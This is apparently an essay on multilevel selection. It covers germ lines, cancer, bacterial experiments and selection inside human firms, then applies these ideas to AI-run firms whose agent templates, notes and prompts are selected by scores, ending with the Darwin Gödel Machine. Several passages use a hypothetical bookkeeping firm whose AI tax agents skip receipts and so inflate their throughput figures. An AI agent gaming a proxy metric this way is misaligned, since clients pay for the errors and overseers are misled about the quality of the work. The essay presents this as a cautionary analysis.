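| Collective | How a new one begins (B) | Which parts can found it (G) | Integration (I) |
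|---|---|---|---|
| Human | One cell | A small set of cells, separate from early in life | High |
| Oak | One cell | Cells on every branch | High |
| Aspen spreading by its roots | A shoot many cells wide | Many parts of the root system | High |
| *Volvox*, a colonial green alga | One cell | Specialised reproductive cells | Moderate |
| Slime mould | Many separate amoebae crawl together | The cells that become spores | Fairly tight, but temporary |
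| Buffalo herd | The herd splits | Most adults | Low |

A group can rank high on one of these scales and low on another. Oaks have little reproductive specialisation, and slime moulds have no bottleneck. A honeybee colony has a queen that reproduces, while many other bee species have no such division. Integration also affects competition, since a gut cell can gain little by starving the immune cells that protect it from infection. But some members of an interdependent group can still reproduce at the others' expense, so integration alone doesn't determine which cells leave descendants in the next generation.

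### What a germ line does

Mammal embryos set aside the cells that will later produce eggs or sperm. One effect is that no other cells can contribute to the next generation. A mutation in a skin cell can spread through a patch of skin, but it can't reach an egg or sperm.

A germ line also limits the number of cell divisions in which a heritable mutant can arise. Building a body of about 10¹³ cells takes about 10¹³ divisions, and if all the cells divided in step, each would be some 43 divisions from the fertilised egg. Suppose the embryo sets aside 30 cells after ten doublings, and these double ten more times to make eggs. Each egg is then 20 divisions from the start and carries about 36 new point mutations, compared with about 77 in a cell 43 divisions from the start. The germ line reduces the opportunities for a heritable mutant to arise by much more. A mutation that occurs once in a billion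 divisions would arise about 10,000 times in building the whole body, but would have only about a one in 30,000 chance of arising in the roughly 32,000 divisions that lead to the eggs. These numbers are invented, and they fit females much better than males, who produce sperm throughout adult life.

The third effect is that when a mutation does arise and spread in the body, selection cannot build on that gain in the next generation. Imagine a simple animal with no germ line, whose young each grow from a large random sample of its cells. One cell in a hundred carries a mutation that doubles the ratio of carriers to other cells over each lifetime. Unless selection between animals stopped them, the carriers would make up 91% of all cells after ten generations, even if the mutation made the animal weaker. Now suppose that the sample comes only from cells that the animal set aside before the competition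 began. The ratio in the rest of the body still doubles over each lifetime, but every new animal starts with 1% carriers, as its parent did.

This third effect does not apply to cells in the germ line. If one of them outgrows its neighbours and produces more of the eggs or sperm, its advantage passes to the next generation. Competition that affects the next generation therefore continues, but only within this small population of cells, where a late or small advantage has less time to spread.

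Many tissues repeat the arrangement on a smaller scale. A few long-lived stem cells renew the tissue, while the specialised cells that do its work divide only a limited number of times and then die, so a mutation in a specialised gut cell disappears within the animal's lifetime. Germain reports that many authors regard this architecture as an adaptation against cancer.

### Starting from one cell

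Even with a perfect germ line, if each new body starts from several genetically different cells, the mutants among them could compete inside it from its first day. A one-cell bottleneck prevents this because a sample of one cell contains no variation among cells.

Suppose that a share p of a parent's germ cells carry a mutation, and that each offspring starts from n of these cells, drawn at random. Score a cell 1 if it carries the mutation and 0 if it doesn't. The total variance, p(1 − p), then splits into two parts:

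variance between offspring = p(1 − p)/n

average variance inside an offspring = p(1 − p)(1 − 1/n)

With n = 1, the variance within offspring is zero. If 10% of the germ cells carry the mutation, one offspring in ten consists entirely of carriers and the other nine have none. With n = 100, 99% of the variance stays within offspring. Nearly all offspring start with a mixture close to the parent's, typically 7% to 13% carriers.

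The bottleneck thus moves variation from within bodies to between them, where selection can act on whole animals. Suppose the mutation makes a cell take more than its share of food. In a mixed body, its carriers benefit from the restraint of other cells. In a body that grew from one carrier, every cell takes too much, and the whole animal suffers the harm. Selection between the imaginary firms Alder and Birch weakened as one firm took over the market, because this used up the differences that selection depended on. In animals, the bottleneck turns new mutations into differences between bodies in every generation.

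Godfrey-Smith stresses that bottlenecks also make it easier for selection to change whole bodies. Because growth starts again from a single cell, a small mutation in that cell can alter everything that develops afterwards, while a change of the same size in one cell of an adult alters a patch of tissue at most.

The bottleneck never removes all variation. New mutations begin to accumulate at the first division, and a fertilised egg contains many mitochondria, which descend from free-living bacteria and still reproduce partly on their own schedule. Some animals also exchange cells after the bottleneck. Marmosets, for example, are usually born as fraternal twins whose placentas were linked in the womb, so each twin carries cells from the other.

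An organism can pass through a narrow stage in its life cycle without reproducing. Many animals lose most of their cells during metamorphosis and rebuild themselves from the rest, but each larva becomes at most one adult. If no member of a population multiplies, members can differ in fitness only if some die without replacement, so the population keeps shrinking. For selection among collectives to continue, a collective must be able to found more than one successor.

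### Cancer and the limits of suppression

Germ lines and bottlenecks protect the next generation from competition among body cells, but they do much less to protect the body in which the competition happens. Cancer cells divide without the usual signals and despite signals to stop, fail to die when they should, and invade other tissue. Some cell lineages in a tumour die out while others thrive, and biologists can reconstruct their family trees from mutations. Godfrey-Smith describes cancer as de-Darwinization in reverse, because a cancer cell's own properties again influence how many descendants it leaves.

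A tumour's cells almost always die with their host, so no later tumour inherits the traits they evolved. The exceptions are a few transmissible cancers, such as those of Tasmanian devils, whose cells pass from one animal to another. Natural selection on whole animals can favour better defences in later generations, including immune cells that find and destroy abnormal cells, but it can't rescue an animal that already has a tumour.

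Germain accepts that selection occurs in tumours but thinks many researchers expect too much of it. They find that some cell lines outlast others, which is natural selection, and infer that the tumour is evolving in the stronger sense of accumulating adaptations. He compares cancer cells with healthy ones on the six of Godfrey-Smith's scales where he most expects a difference. Cancer cells have far more variation. The least stable tumours are often the most aggressive, which suggests that cancer cells avoid error catastrophe despite their high mutation rate. He expects their fitness landscape to be somewhat more rugged, since evolution has had no chance to smooth the effects of small changes in cancerous cells as it has in healthy ones.

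Germain's findings on integration and on S count against the view that cancer cells compete freely. Tumours cause new blood vessels to grow, but a vessel feeds a whole region, so a cell that helps to produce one gains little over the neighbours it competes with. A cell's surroundings also strongly affect whether it behaves as a cancer cell. Researchers have made cells turn cancerous by altering the genes of adjacent cells, and some cancer cells lose their cancerous character when injected into an embryo. Germain warns that one of the early embryo studies should be read with caution because an author later reported fraudulent results on another subject.

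Some cancers have something like a germ line. In the cancer stem cell model, a small group of slowly dividing cells maintains the tumour, and all the others stop after a limited number of divisions. Myeloid leukaemia fits this model well, so most of its cells leave no lasting line of descendants, as in healthy tissue. Melanoma, a skin cancer, fits it badly, and Germain scores its cells much lower on reproductive specialisation and higher on S, which makes them more Darwinian. Even under this model, a tumour can evolve if stem cells are common, perhaps a tenth of the tumour, or if ordinary tumour cells can turn back into stem cells.

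He concludes that cancer cells are minimal Darwinian populations and, in most cases, far from paradigm ones. Most of their apparent adaptations reuse abilities that healthy cells already have, so selection did not have to build them step by step. This makes cancer a less reassuring case than it might seem, because a line of cells can kill an animal after very little evolution, using machinery that the animal's ancestors evolved for other purposes.

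### Plants manage without an early germ line

Oaks are large, long-lived and complex, but they do not set aside a germ line early in life. Each branch grows from dividing cells at its tip, and a mutation in one of these cells can pass to its descendants as the branch lengthens. Each branch makes its own pollen and ovules, so a mutation that makes one branch grow faster can end up in more acorns. Two branches of an old oak may have separated hundreds of years ago, and Godfrey-Smith treats them as separate evolutionary lineages.

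Every acorn, however, starts a tree from a single cell. If that cell carries a mutation that helped a branch at the tree's expense, all the new tree's cells inherit it. The tree then has no unmutated branches to offset the harm, and selection between trees can remove the mutation. Plant cells also have rigid walls, which largely keep mutant cells from spreading through the plant as a cancer spreads through an animal. An early germ line is one way to limit selection among cells, and a single-cell bottleneck combined with a rigid structure can have much the same effect.

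The way a grapevine reproduces determines which of its cells can leave descendants in the next plant. The growing tip of a vine has three layers of cells, and only the second produces pollen and ovules. Pinot meunier, a champagne grape, has a mutation in the first layer that makes the plant smaller and its grapes ripen earlier. In a vine that reproduced by seed, this mutation would have died with the plant. But growers have propagated this variety for hundreds of years from cuttings, which contain all three layers. A first-layer cell in a French Pinot meunier vine is now more closely related to first-layer cells in the same variety in New Zealand than to the second-layer cells beside it.

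The mutated cells gained descendants around the world without having to change, because growers gave them another way to reproduce, through cuttings. A cutting is many cells wide, so it also preserved the mixture of cells that a seed would have broken up.

### Bacteria that used cheats as a germ line

Modern animals and plants can show what bottlenecks and germ lines do, but not how groups of cells first acquired them. Hammerschmidt, Rose and colleagues (2014), in *Life cycles, fitness decoupling and the evolution of multicellularity*, studied one way this could have begun, using the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*. In an unshaken tube of broth, some of its cells produce a sticky polymer and form a mat at the surface, where oxygen is plentiful. Making the polymer uses resources, so mutants that stop making it grow faster. They still benefit from the mat, but they weaken it, and eventually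 it collapses. Biologists call the polymer-producing cells cooperators and the mutants cheats, without implying that bacteria have intentions.

The experiment selected for mats whose lines of descent persisted. A line that failed to complete its life cycle went extinct, and descendants of a surviving line could take its place. Rose's doctoral thesis, *The Evolution of Multicellularity* (2014), describes two versions. In the cheat-purging version, a single cooperator founded each new mat, so no cheats passed into it. In the cheat-embracing version, the mat had to produce cheats, which dispersed and founded the next group. Those cheats could not form a mat, so their descendants had to include new cooperators before the cycle could start again.

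The cheat-purging version has a one-cell bottleneck and removes the harmful type in every generation, so it looks like the better design. After ten generations of selection between mats, its lines had become highly cooperative and its mats were better at leaving offspring mats. But Rose traced the improvement to selection on the cells, because better cells also made better mats. In the same way, Williams's herds of fast deer outlast other herds only because each deer is fast.

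In the cheat-embracing lines, the mats left more offspring mats than their ancestors had, while the individual cells became less fit. The lines had become better at moving from mat to dispersing cells and back to mat. Neither type of cell could complete that cycle unless the other followed it, so this ability belonged to the line as a whole. Hammerschmidt and colleagues had reasoned that competition among lineages might let mutations that help over a full life cycle outcompete mutations that disrupt it. The cooperators came to serve as a body and the cheats as a germ line, so conflict between cells produced a primitive reproductive division of labour.

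Rose calls this the first experimental evidence of a major transition in individuality. That is a strong claim, but she also divides such transitions into three stages: cells cooperate in groups, the groups become units of selection, and only then do the groups evolve complex adaptations of their own. The mats reached the second stage at most. The finding that group fitness rose while cell fitness fell also depends on how one measures each. Bourrat argues that such gaps reflect different periods or environments. His argument applies here because a cell's growth over a few days and a line's survival over a full cycle are different tests.

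In a later experiment, described in *Meta-population structure and the evolutionary transition to multicellularity*, Rose, Hammerschmidt and colleagues compared lines that stayed separate throughout with lines whose cells mixed and competed intensely during dispersal. Mixing favoured traits that made cells grow faster at the expense of traits that helped the group, and a mathematical model supported the result. A separate germ line within each group was therefore not enough to suppress competition among cells. The germ lines of different groups also had to stay separate, or the competition moved to the dispersal stage.

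### Ecological scaffolding

The researchers imposed the bacteria's life cycle by supplying separate tubes, deciding when each generation ended and moving the founding cells. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, defends this kind of outside help as part of an answer to the old puzzle of how groups came to reproduce. Natural selection for groups that reproduce well cannot explain this, because groups must already be able to reproduce before such selection can act on them.

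Rainey, who also worked on the *Pseudomonas* experiment, argues that the environment can supply the missing properties first, which he calls ecological scaffolding. This differs from Godfrey-Smith's scaffolded reproducers, which depend on outside machinery to copy them. Rainey's example is a pond in which oxygen is scarce except at the surface. Bacteria can live at the surface only by clinging to reeds, and a single cell settles on each reed and grows into a mat. The gaps between the reeds keep the mats separate, so they can differ. When a mat grows too heavy and sinks, a cell from another mat may colonise the empty reed, and the new mat resembles the one that cell came from.

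The mats now vary, reproduce and resemble their parents, although no cell has evolved the ability to cause this. Selection acts on two timescales, one set by how fast cells divide and the other by how often mats die and free a reed. Cells that grow fast but produce a short-lived mat lose out over the longer timescale to slower-growing cells that put resources into adhesive. Continued selection may then favour mats that control their own reproduction, for example by regularly releasing dispersing cells, and mats that do so no longer need the reeds.

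Rainey also reports an experiment on communities of two *P. fluorescens* strains that differed only in a fluorescent protein, one red and the other green. An equal mixture looked yellow. His laboratory put this mixture into 60 wells of a plate. Every 48 hours the researchers chose 30 of the 60 communities, took two samples of about 100 cells from each and used the 60 samples to start new communities in fresh wells. The other 30 communities died out. In one treatment the researchers chose the yellowest communities, and in the other they chose at random.

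The green cells grew slightly faster. After 35 rounds, or 70 days, the randomly chosen communities had all turned green, while those the researchers had selected for yellow remained yellow. Selection between wells had held back selection within them, even though the communities had no germ line or policing and each was founded by a hundred cells. With an even mixture, sampling alone would make the share of green cells vary between founding groups with a standard deviation of about five percentage points, which provided some of the variation between wells that selection needed.

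This stability depended on people discarding half of the communities every two days. The two strains did not interact at the start, so nothing ensured that a yellow parent would have yellow offspring. Rainey predicts from theory that further selection will favour mutations that bind the strains together, for instance by making red and green cells stick to each other, and that such communities might then stay yellow without help. The 35 rounds show that an outside selector can maintain a trait of the group. To test whether the group had become a unit of its own, one could stop selecting and see whether it stayed yellow.

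Rainey's title refers to a larger speculation that people and AI devices could become a single unit of selection. Society might require everyone to carry a device, and children's devices might inherit the algorithms of their parents' devices. Person-device pairs would then vary and produce new pairs that resembled them, and selection on the pairs would tend to make person and device more dependent on each other. He considers this transition realistic and worries about who might steer it. However, the mechanism seems slow because a human generation takes decades. A device that received new software from its manufacturer every few months would also keep little of what it had inherited.

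## What human firms show about internal selection

Human firms have nothing like a germ line. A manager who moves to a competitor takes along the habits that won the new job, and those habits can outlast the firm that first rewarded them. The psychologist Donald Campbell argued in a 1994 chapter, "How Individual and Face-to-Face-Group Selection Undermine Firm Selection in Organizational Evolution", that such movement stops selection between firms from producing well-run ones. Other scholars have described firms that seem to owe their survival to internal competition. All of them studied human firms, so their findings apply to AI-run firms only by analogy.

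### Careers and cliques

Businesses open and go bankrupt at a high rate, which looks like strong selection between firms. *Selection of Organization at the Social Level* (Heylighen and Campbell, 1995) summarises Campbell's reasons for doubting that this selection works well. It would work best if many firms competed in one market, few people moved between them, and any firm hiring an outside executive judged the candidate by the record of their previous company. In practice, firms often hire on personal reputation. An executive becomes known for introducing some change and usually gets the next job before anyone can tell whether the change worked.

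A hypothetical example shows how much faster executives can spread a practice than bankruptcy removes it. Suppose that cutting maintenance raises a firm's profit for two years but also raises its yearly risk of failure from 5% to 10%. If the extra failures were the only influence, the share of firms that skimp on maintenance would halve in about 13 years. Now suppose that every such firm loses one executive to another firm every two years, and that the executive makes the same cut there. While the practice is rare, its share would grow about 1.8-fold every two years, only slightly less than the doubling expected without the extra failures.

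Firms could in principle catch bad changes early by measuring them, but Campbell held that a firm's internal figures lose their validity once people believe the figures affect personnel decisions. When owners judge managers by the share price, managers put off maintenance and make other choices that harm the firm later. Campbell also objected to leveraged buyouts, in which a buyer puts an effective firm into heavy debt. The firm may then fail for reasons that have little to do with how well its people work.

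The other half of the thesis is that small groups of people who work side by side become loyal to one another and treat customers, other divisions and higher management as outsiders. Group members know which colleagues do slovenly work, but they cover for them and feel morally right in doing so. Heylighen and Campbell report that some Japanese factories used this knowledge to the firm's advantage by holding the whole work group responsible for defects.

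Campbell argues from general reasoning and from contrasts between American, Soviet and Japanese industry, but does not measure how fast practices spread by either route. The contrast with Japan also looks less decisive after its long stagnation. The point about careers is stronger than the point about cliques because it requires only that practices travel with individuals and that employers judge them too soon. Agent templates that move from one company to another, as Paperclip's packages allow, could meet both conditions. The point about cliques depends on human loyalty, and it is an open question whether AI agents have anything similar.

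### Obstacles to an integrated firm

Heylighen and Campbell place the argument in a wider theory of why groups seldom become well-integrated wholes. One obstacle is that similar members need the same resources and compete for them by the same means. Trees in a forest, for example, grow tall to escape each other's shade, and end up with no more light than before and a greater risk of falling in a storm. Members with different tasks compete less and can help one another, but competition among similar members makes it harder for them to become different.

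The other obstacle is speed. Heylighen and Campbell argue that evolution generally works faster on parts than on wholes because a whole has many more possible arrangements. If each of a firm's ten departments could adopt any of four routines, a department would have four options to try, while the firm would have 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations. Each department will probably find the routine that suits it best long before the firm finds the best combination.

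This does harm only if the departments affect one another. Otherwise, as Heylighen and Campbell acknowledge, the best routine for each would also be best for the firm. The argument also assumes blind trial and error, whereas a manager can think about how two departments fit together and skip most of the million combinations. The argument therefore applies best to the parts of a firm that nobody plans.

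Even a firm that found a good combination could lose it to free riders, members who share the benefits of cooperation without contributing. Ants largely avoid this problem because most workers can't reproduce, but people compete with the same colleagues they cooperate with. Heylighen and Campbell conclude that human societies depend on a mix of mutual monitoring, conscience, law and markets, each with its own failings. Monitoring, for example, works among people who see each other daily but weakens as the group grows.

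Johnson, Price and Van Vugt are more hopeful about firms. In ProSocial World's *Darwin's Invisible Hand* (2013), they summarise their argument that if selection acted mainly on firms, it would favour employees who serve their firm and suppress self-interest. They say that people who describe the market as a struggle for survival tend to conclude the opposite, that selfishness is natural in business, because they overlook that the competitors are firms, which are groups.

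Johnson and colleagues resolve this by arguing that selection has acted on individuals and groups together. In their view, our ancestors benefited as individuals from cooperating in groups, so people now bring to work a wish for prestige, a dislike of free riders and a sensitivity to unfair treatment. A well-designed firm uses these tendencies to align private and common interests. This is compatible with much of what Campbell wrote, since he was concerned with the practices that spread through careers today, while Johnson and colleagues were concerned with the dispositions employees already have. AI agents have no such ancestry. They may have learned cooperative habits from human writing or deliberate training, but a firm's designer would have to test for those habits.

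### Intel's rule for factory space

Firms cannot avoid some internal selection. Markets reward organisations, and each firm then rewards its own employees and ideas through its accounts and incentives, as the management scholar Daniel Levinthal points out in *Evolutionary Processes and Organizational Adaptation*. He therefore treats the firm as an artificial selection environment. The firm has to decide which people and projects deserve credit for a profit they produced together, and how well it does so depends on the criterion it uses.

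The best-known favourable case is Intel. In the 1970s it introduced DRAMs, a type of memory chip, and microprocessors, the chips that do a computer's central processing. The management scholar Robert Burgelman studied Intel's strategy from the inside. In *Intraorganizational Ecology of Strategy Making and Organizational Adaptation* (1991), he examined how selection inside a firm may combine with selection outside it. He treated the firm as an ecology of projects that compete for money, staff and top managers' attention. Some projects fit the official strategy and others begin outside it.

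Intel allocated factory space by a rule that favoured the product with the highest profit margin per wafer, the silicon disc on which a factory makes many chips at once. Suppose a wafer yields either 200 memory chips with a margin of $8 each or 60 processors with a margin of $20 each. Memory earns $1,600 per wafer and processors earn $1,200, so memory gets the space. If a price war cuts the margin on memory chips to $3, memory earns only $600 per wafer. A planner who follows the rule then gives the space to processors, regardless of the company's strategy for memory.

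Intel's main price competition came from Japanese manufacturers, who made memory chips at much lower cost. According to Burgelman, middle managers shifted capacity towards microprocessors in 1983 and 1984, and in effect took Intel out of the DRAM business. Internal selection had thus led to the right decision before Gordon Moore and Andrew Grove, who led the company, endorsed it and moved Intel's engineers to microprocessors too.

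A simulation study, *Revisiting the Theory of Intra-Organizational Ecology and Organizational Change*, restates Burgelman's theory as a set of feedback loops. If a firm allocates resources according to its official strategy, the core business gets most of them and grows, which seems to confirm the strategy. Allocating resources by a financial rule weakens this loop because the market can change the figures the rule uses. The loop persists because an established business has had years to build skills and can show good returns, while a new one must first spend money to acquire those skills. New projects therefore need slack, meaning resources the firm has not yet committed.

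The bookkeeping firm with the receipt-skipping template also used a number to allocate capacity, but the number was misleading. It used returns finished per hour, which leaves out the errors that clients will eventually pay for, while margin per wafer comes close to what the market pays a chip-maker for. A chip-maker also learns its margin soon after a sale, whereas a fine for a bad tax return may arrive a year later. The comparison suggests that internal selection helps a firm when the criterion tracks the firm's own success and the results arrive before the next round of copying.

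Intel's managers also worked under favourable conditions. Burgelman allowed that the company might have been lucky, since it could at first convert its factories fairly easily from one kind of chip to another. A firm that had to build new factories could not have made the change in small steps. Rumelt notes in *Intel's Fall From Grace* that microprocessors were already profitable and growing, which made it easier to leave the memory business.

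The wafer rule also can't explain the whole recovery. Intel seemed close to bankruptcy in 1985 and 1986, after the shift in capacity, but by 1992 it was the largest semiconductor manufacturer in the world. *Confronting the Japanese Challenge* (Lécuyer 2019) argues that this required a reform of manufacturing. In 1986, about 75% of the chips made in Japanese factories were good, compared with about 60% in American ones. Intel's new head of manufacturing, Craig Barrett, had his engineers adopt Japanese methods and develop some of their own. Meanwhile, Moore and Grove had decided that Intel would be the sole supplier of its new 386 processor, which gave it control of the price just before demand for personal computers boomed.

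Top management made these decisions. The wafer rule could move capacity between products that Intel already knew how to make, but it could not raise the share of good chips. Under Grove, chief executive from 1987 to 1998, Intel largely replaced its internal competition with a single strategy built around the personal computer. Much of its greatest growth therefore came after it had given up the kind of competition that the case is supposed to support, although the new strategy also tied the company closely to one market.

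### IBM's new businesses

A rule that works for established products can kill new ones. IBM tried to prevent this with a programme called Emerging Business Opportunities, which gave new ventures experienced leaders and protected budgets, and reviewed them by milestones instead of current profit. In a 2009 article, Charles O'Reilly, Bruce Harreld and Michael Tushman credited the programme with more than $15 billion of growth between 2000 and 2005. Harreld had been IBM's head of strategy, so the article is not a disinterested source.

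IBM still selected among its ventures, but it used a second criterion and waited longer. Levinthal gives reasons for both. Encouraging many different projects achieves little if one test then eliminates all the unusual ones, and a central authority finds it hard to apply several tests at once. For example, desktop computer makers saw little value in smaller, lighter disk drives, but the new laptop makers wanted them, so a drive firm that asked only its existing customers would have dropped a good product. An AI-run firm whose managers are all copies of one agent could easily end up with a single test, unless its designers gave the copies different ones.

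Waiting matters because early results can mislead. Levinthal and Hart Posen compared perfecting one part of a new business first, such as its technology, with developing its technology, manufacturing and marketing together. Projects that perfect one part first improve quickly and so survive early reviews more often, but their early results are a poor guide to how the whole business will perform. Early reviews also change which strategy looks better. Among the projects that survive them, those that develop the parts together do better on average, but without any early reviews, they do worse on average.

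There is no equally simple rule for how long to wait. Moving money into new ventures too soon underfunds the core business that pays for them, while moving it too late delays the learning that could make them profitable. Burgelman thought Intel would probably have done worse if it had left the memory chip business earlier.

The Intel and IBM cases can't show how often internal selection helps. Researchers wrote about these companies because both did well, so the comparison leaves out firms that ran similar contests between projects and went out of business, as well as firms that recovered without such contests. Intel had spare resources as well as its wafer rule, and one company's history isn't enough to separate their effects. To judge IBM's figure, we would need to know what the same people and money would have earned elsewhere in the company. The two cases do show that internal selection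 and adaptation can go together, which a strict reading of Campbell's title might seem to rule out.

### Competition between firms and trust within them

If selection between firms restrains selfishness inside them, people in more competitive industries should cooperate better. Francois, Fujiwara and van Ypersele (2018), in *The origins of human prosociality*, tested a version of this prediction by measuring generalised trust, the belief that most people can be trusted, in surveys and a laboratory experiment. Trust rose with competition in all four comparisons: among workers in firms that faced more competition, residents of states where competition increased, people who moved to more competitive industries, and laboratory participants placed in competing groups.

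The comparison of people who moved is useful because it follows the same individuals. If trusting people merely tended to work in competitive industries, moving should not change their answers. But people choose when to move, and whatever prompted the move might also have affected their trust.

The experiment used a public goods game, in which each member of a group decides how much money to put into a common pool that everyone in the group then shares. In the standard version, each person earns more by keeping their money, and contributions usually decline over repeated rounds. In the competitive version, members shared their group's pool only if the group had contributed at least as much as another, randomly chosen group. This made contributing riskier, but contributions were higher in every round than in the standard version and did not decline. Participants in the competitive version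 also reported more trust in people generally afterwards.

Francois and colleagues regard their results as consistent with cultural group selection, in which groups with cooperative norms outcompete others and their norms spread. The experiment alone does not require that explanation, because competition also changed each person's payoff from contributing. Suppose that four people play, the organisers double the pool, and the rival group has put in 24 units. If the other three have contributed 20, the fourth can add 4, matching the rival group, and receive 12, a quarter of the doubled pool. A fourth player who keeps the 4 units loses the 12. In the standard game, contributing those 4 units would return only 2 to the player. A person could respond to these payoffs without having inherited any norm from a successful group.

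*Between-group competition and human cooperation* reports another experiment, in which cooperation rose sharply when groups competed, even though the researchers formed new groups in every round and no group had time to pass anything on. Competition also raised average earnings, whereas in many experiments with punishment the costs of punishing outweigh the gains from cooperation.

Trust is also an imperfect measure of how well colleagues treat each other. Liu, Lin and Xin (2014), in *The Effects of Within- and Between-Group Competition on Trust and Trustworthiness*, had acquaintances play an investment game, in which one player entrusts money to another, who decides how much to return. Players showed more trust when they competed for rewards, whether against other groups or within their own. But those who competed within their own group were less trustworthy than players in the other conditions.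 A survey that measured only trust could miss this difference. This is less of a problem for Francois and colleagues' experiment, which also recorded contributions.

The participants in the experiments could adjust at once because they knew about the rival group and stood to lose money. In an AI-run firm, the agent instance that prepares the bakery's tax return may have no information about the firm's competitors, and its template gains nothing from the firm's success unless someone has linked the two. The experiments suggest that designers would have to make this link for competition between firms to influence the agents quickly. Otherwise, competition could influence them only slowly, by closing some firms and letting others grow.

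### Why corporations hardly evolve

Closing firms does little to raise efficiency if the survivors can't reproduce. In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, Gwern observes that corporations vary and undergo selection but do not replicate. Some are far more efficient than others, and the gaps persist for years. If the efficient ones could clone themselves, their descendants would have taken over one industry after another, and even better variants would then have replaced them. But a good company's spin-off may have none of the qualities that made the parent good. Gwern thinks an average corporation today is little more efficient than one of fifty years ago, apart from what new technology has added.

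Parts of a firm can spread even when the whole firm cannot. Lécuyer describes how American carmakers adopted just-in-time delivery and lean production from Toyota and Nissan, and how steelmakers adopted Japanese quality control. In his account, the American firms and industries that survived were those that made such changes. Intel went further with a method called "copy exactly", fully standardising its factories so that a new process worked in each of them. Human industry therefore has some heredity, but more in practices and factories than in companies. This supports Gwern's view of firms as units, but suggests that his picture of general stagnation is too bleak.

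His other argument explains why selection between firms matters even without replication. If a business's only feedback were whether it went bankrupt, it would have one bit of information about millions of decisions, and nobody could tell which of them had been wrong. Firms therefore make decisions using quicker internal measures, such as the number of daily users. These give far more information, but a firm can improve them for a long time without earning anything. Eventually it has to make a profit or close. The fast process inside the firm may optimize for the wrong target, but it runs within a slower one that tests the real result.

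Gwern's clearest example comes from AI research, where DeepMind trained a population of 30 agents to play capture the flag in teams. During matches, each agent learned from points for events such as capturing a flag. Points come often enough to learn from, but an agent can collect many of them while its team loses. After each set of matches, an outer process judged the agents by whether they had won, and replaced weak ones with slightly altered copies of better ones. It also selected how much value each agent placed on different events, so the agents' internal goals gradually moved closer to winning.

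The inner process doesn't have to involve selection. In this example it is learning, and in a company it may be planning. The same reasoning applies to a manager that copies the agents with the best weekly scores. The manager plays the role of the points within a match, and the market plays the role of the final result.

The outer process that Gwern calls unbiased is unbiased only about whether a firm can stay solvent. Bankruptcy doesn't measure how well the firm serves its customers or the public, and a company that passes its costs to others may survive for a long time. Gwern notes that large firms can rely on monopoly and friendly regulation, and that a company like Sears may take decades to fail. Because this check can be slow, a firm can drift a great deal internally before bankruptcy corrects it.

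### Firms that copy as files

Heylighen and Campbell observed that a message whispered around a circle of people comes back distorted, while a message passed on as a computer file stays much more accurate. A firm whose organisation consists of agent templates and workflow rules could be copied as files. Nobody seems to have studied firms that reproduce this way, so the consequences can only be inferred.

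Most directly, AI-run firms would meet the condition Gwern says human firms lack, at least as organisations. A successful firm could found others that work as it does, so selection between firms could accumulate improvements over generations. Copies would also make market results more informative. An owner could start many identical firms, change one rule in half of them, and attribute any consistent difference in results to that rule. Human firms differ in too many ways for such a clean test.

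If the change raised the chance of surviving a year from 70% to 80%, an owner would still need about 290 firms of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect by the usual statistical standards. Comparing profits would take fewer firms, because profits carry more information than survival does, but it would also favor a firm that had pushed its costs into the following year.

Copying a firm would not show any sooner whether its work was sound, and selection among its agents would continue every week until that became clear. Suppose an owner copied the bookkeeping firm after ten weeks, when most of its tax agents ignored receipts and its weekly figures were their best yet. The copy would have the same fault. If the number of firms doubled every ten weeks, starting from one, and the first fine came after a year, 32 firms would already be making the same mistake.

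Campbell's point about executives also applies to whole firms. A firm can be copied because of a reputation that its results have not yet confirmed. An owner could wait for audited results before copying any firm, but by then a competitor who didn't wait would have dozens of firms and might have taken the clients the careful owner needed to grow.

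## How selection arises among agents inside an AI system

The bookkeeping firm's manager spread a faulty template by starting more instances of it every week. An AI system can also favour some agents, or parts of agents, through other channels. The table applies Lewontin's conditions (variation, heredity and differences in fitness) to five channels, beginning with the number of instances.

| Channel | What varies | What passes on | What decides success | Do the conditions hold? |
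|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of instances | Templates | The whole template | The manager's score | Yes, until only one template is left |
| Routing of work | Agents | Nothing, unless busy agents get more instances | The router's forecast of which agent will do a job best | Not by itself |
| Memories and skills | Notes and written procedures | Their text, when agents reuse or rewrite it | How often agents retrieve them, and the rule for deleting | Only if old notes give rise to new ones |
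| Prompt edits | Versions of a prompt | The winning version, as the basis for the next edit | A test score | Yes, in a very small population |
| Archive of variants | The agents' code | The parent's code with one change | A test score and a rule for choosing parents | Yes |

### From instance counts to prompt edits

When a system changes how many instances of each template it runs, heredity is nearly perfect, because every new instance of a template starts from the same text. Instances don't copy themselves, but selection can still act on them, as it does on viruses, which are copied by their host cells. Changing the number of instances creates no new variants, so this form of selection stops when one template has displaced the rest.

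A router is a program that sends each incoming job to one of several agents. Routing alone is not selection, because getting more work does not give an agent successors, but it becomes selection if the firm starts extra instances of whichever agent has the longest queue. Even then, an agent's success may depend little on its abilities. Suppose a router chooses between two identical agents in proportion to the jobs each has completed, and credits each with one job at the start. In the long run, the first agent's share of the work is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, so there is a one in five chance that one of the two gets more than 90%. If the firm copied the busier agent, that agent's success would be due to luck, and Godfrey-Smith's scale S, which measures how far success depends on a member's own character, would be close to zero.

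Agents also save notes and skills for later jobs. If the firm only deletes notes that agents seldom retrieve, some notes outlast others but none leads to new ones. The conditions for selection hold once agents base new notes on old ones, for example by adapting a procedure for bakeries to florists. A vague note that matches many searches might then leave more descendants than a precise one. *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (Zong, Liu et al., 2026) surveys several systems of this kind, including CORAL, whose agents explore separately but spread attempts, notes and skills through a shared memory. A note can reach every agent in such a system without any template gaining instances, so a firm that counted only instances would miss the note's spread.

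A person or a model edits a prompt, and the firm keeps the new version if it does better on a test. If the firm keeps one version at a time, the population is just the old prompt and the new one. An edit can also win by luck. Suppose an agent solves 40% of its tasks, and ten edits make no difference to it. If the firm tests each edit on a separate set of 50 equally hard tasks, the best of the ten will still score about 51% on average. The firm would keep that edit along with any side effect that the test doesn't measure. PromptBreeder, another system in the survey, also evolves the instructions for making edits, so selection there acts on the source of variation too.

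### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Archives of agent variants come closest to biological evolution. The best-documented example is the system in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which evolves coding agents that use a language model to write and repair software. Because the agents are themselves software, an agent can edit a copy of its own code. The system takes its name from Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design for an AI that changes its own code only when it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are infeasible, so the newer system uses tests instead.

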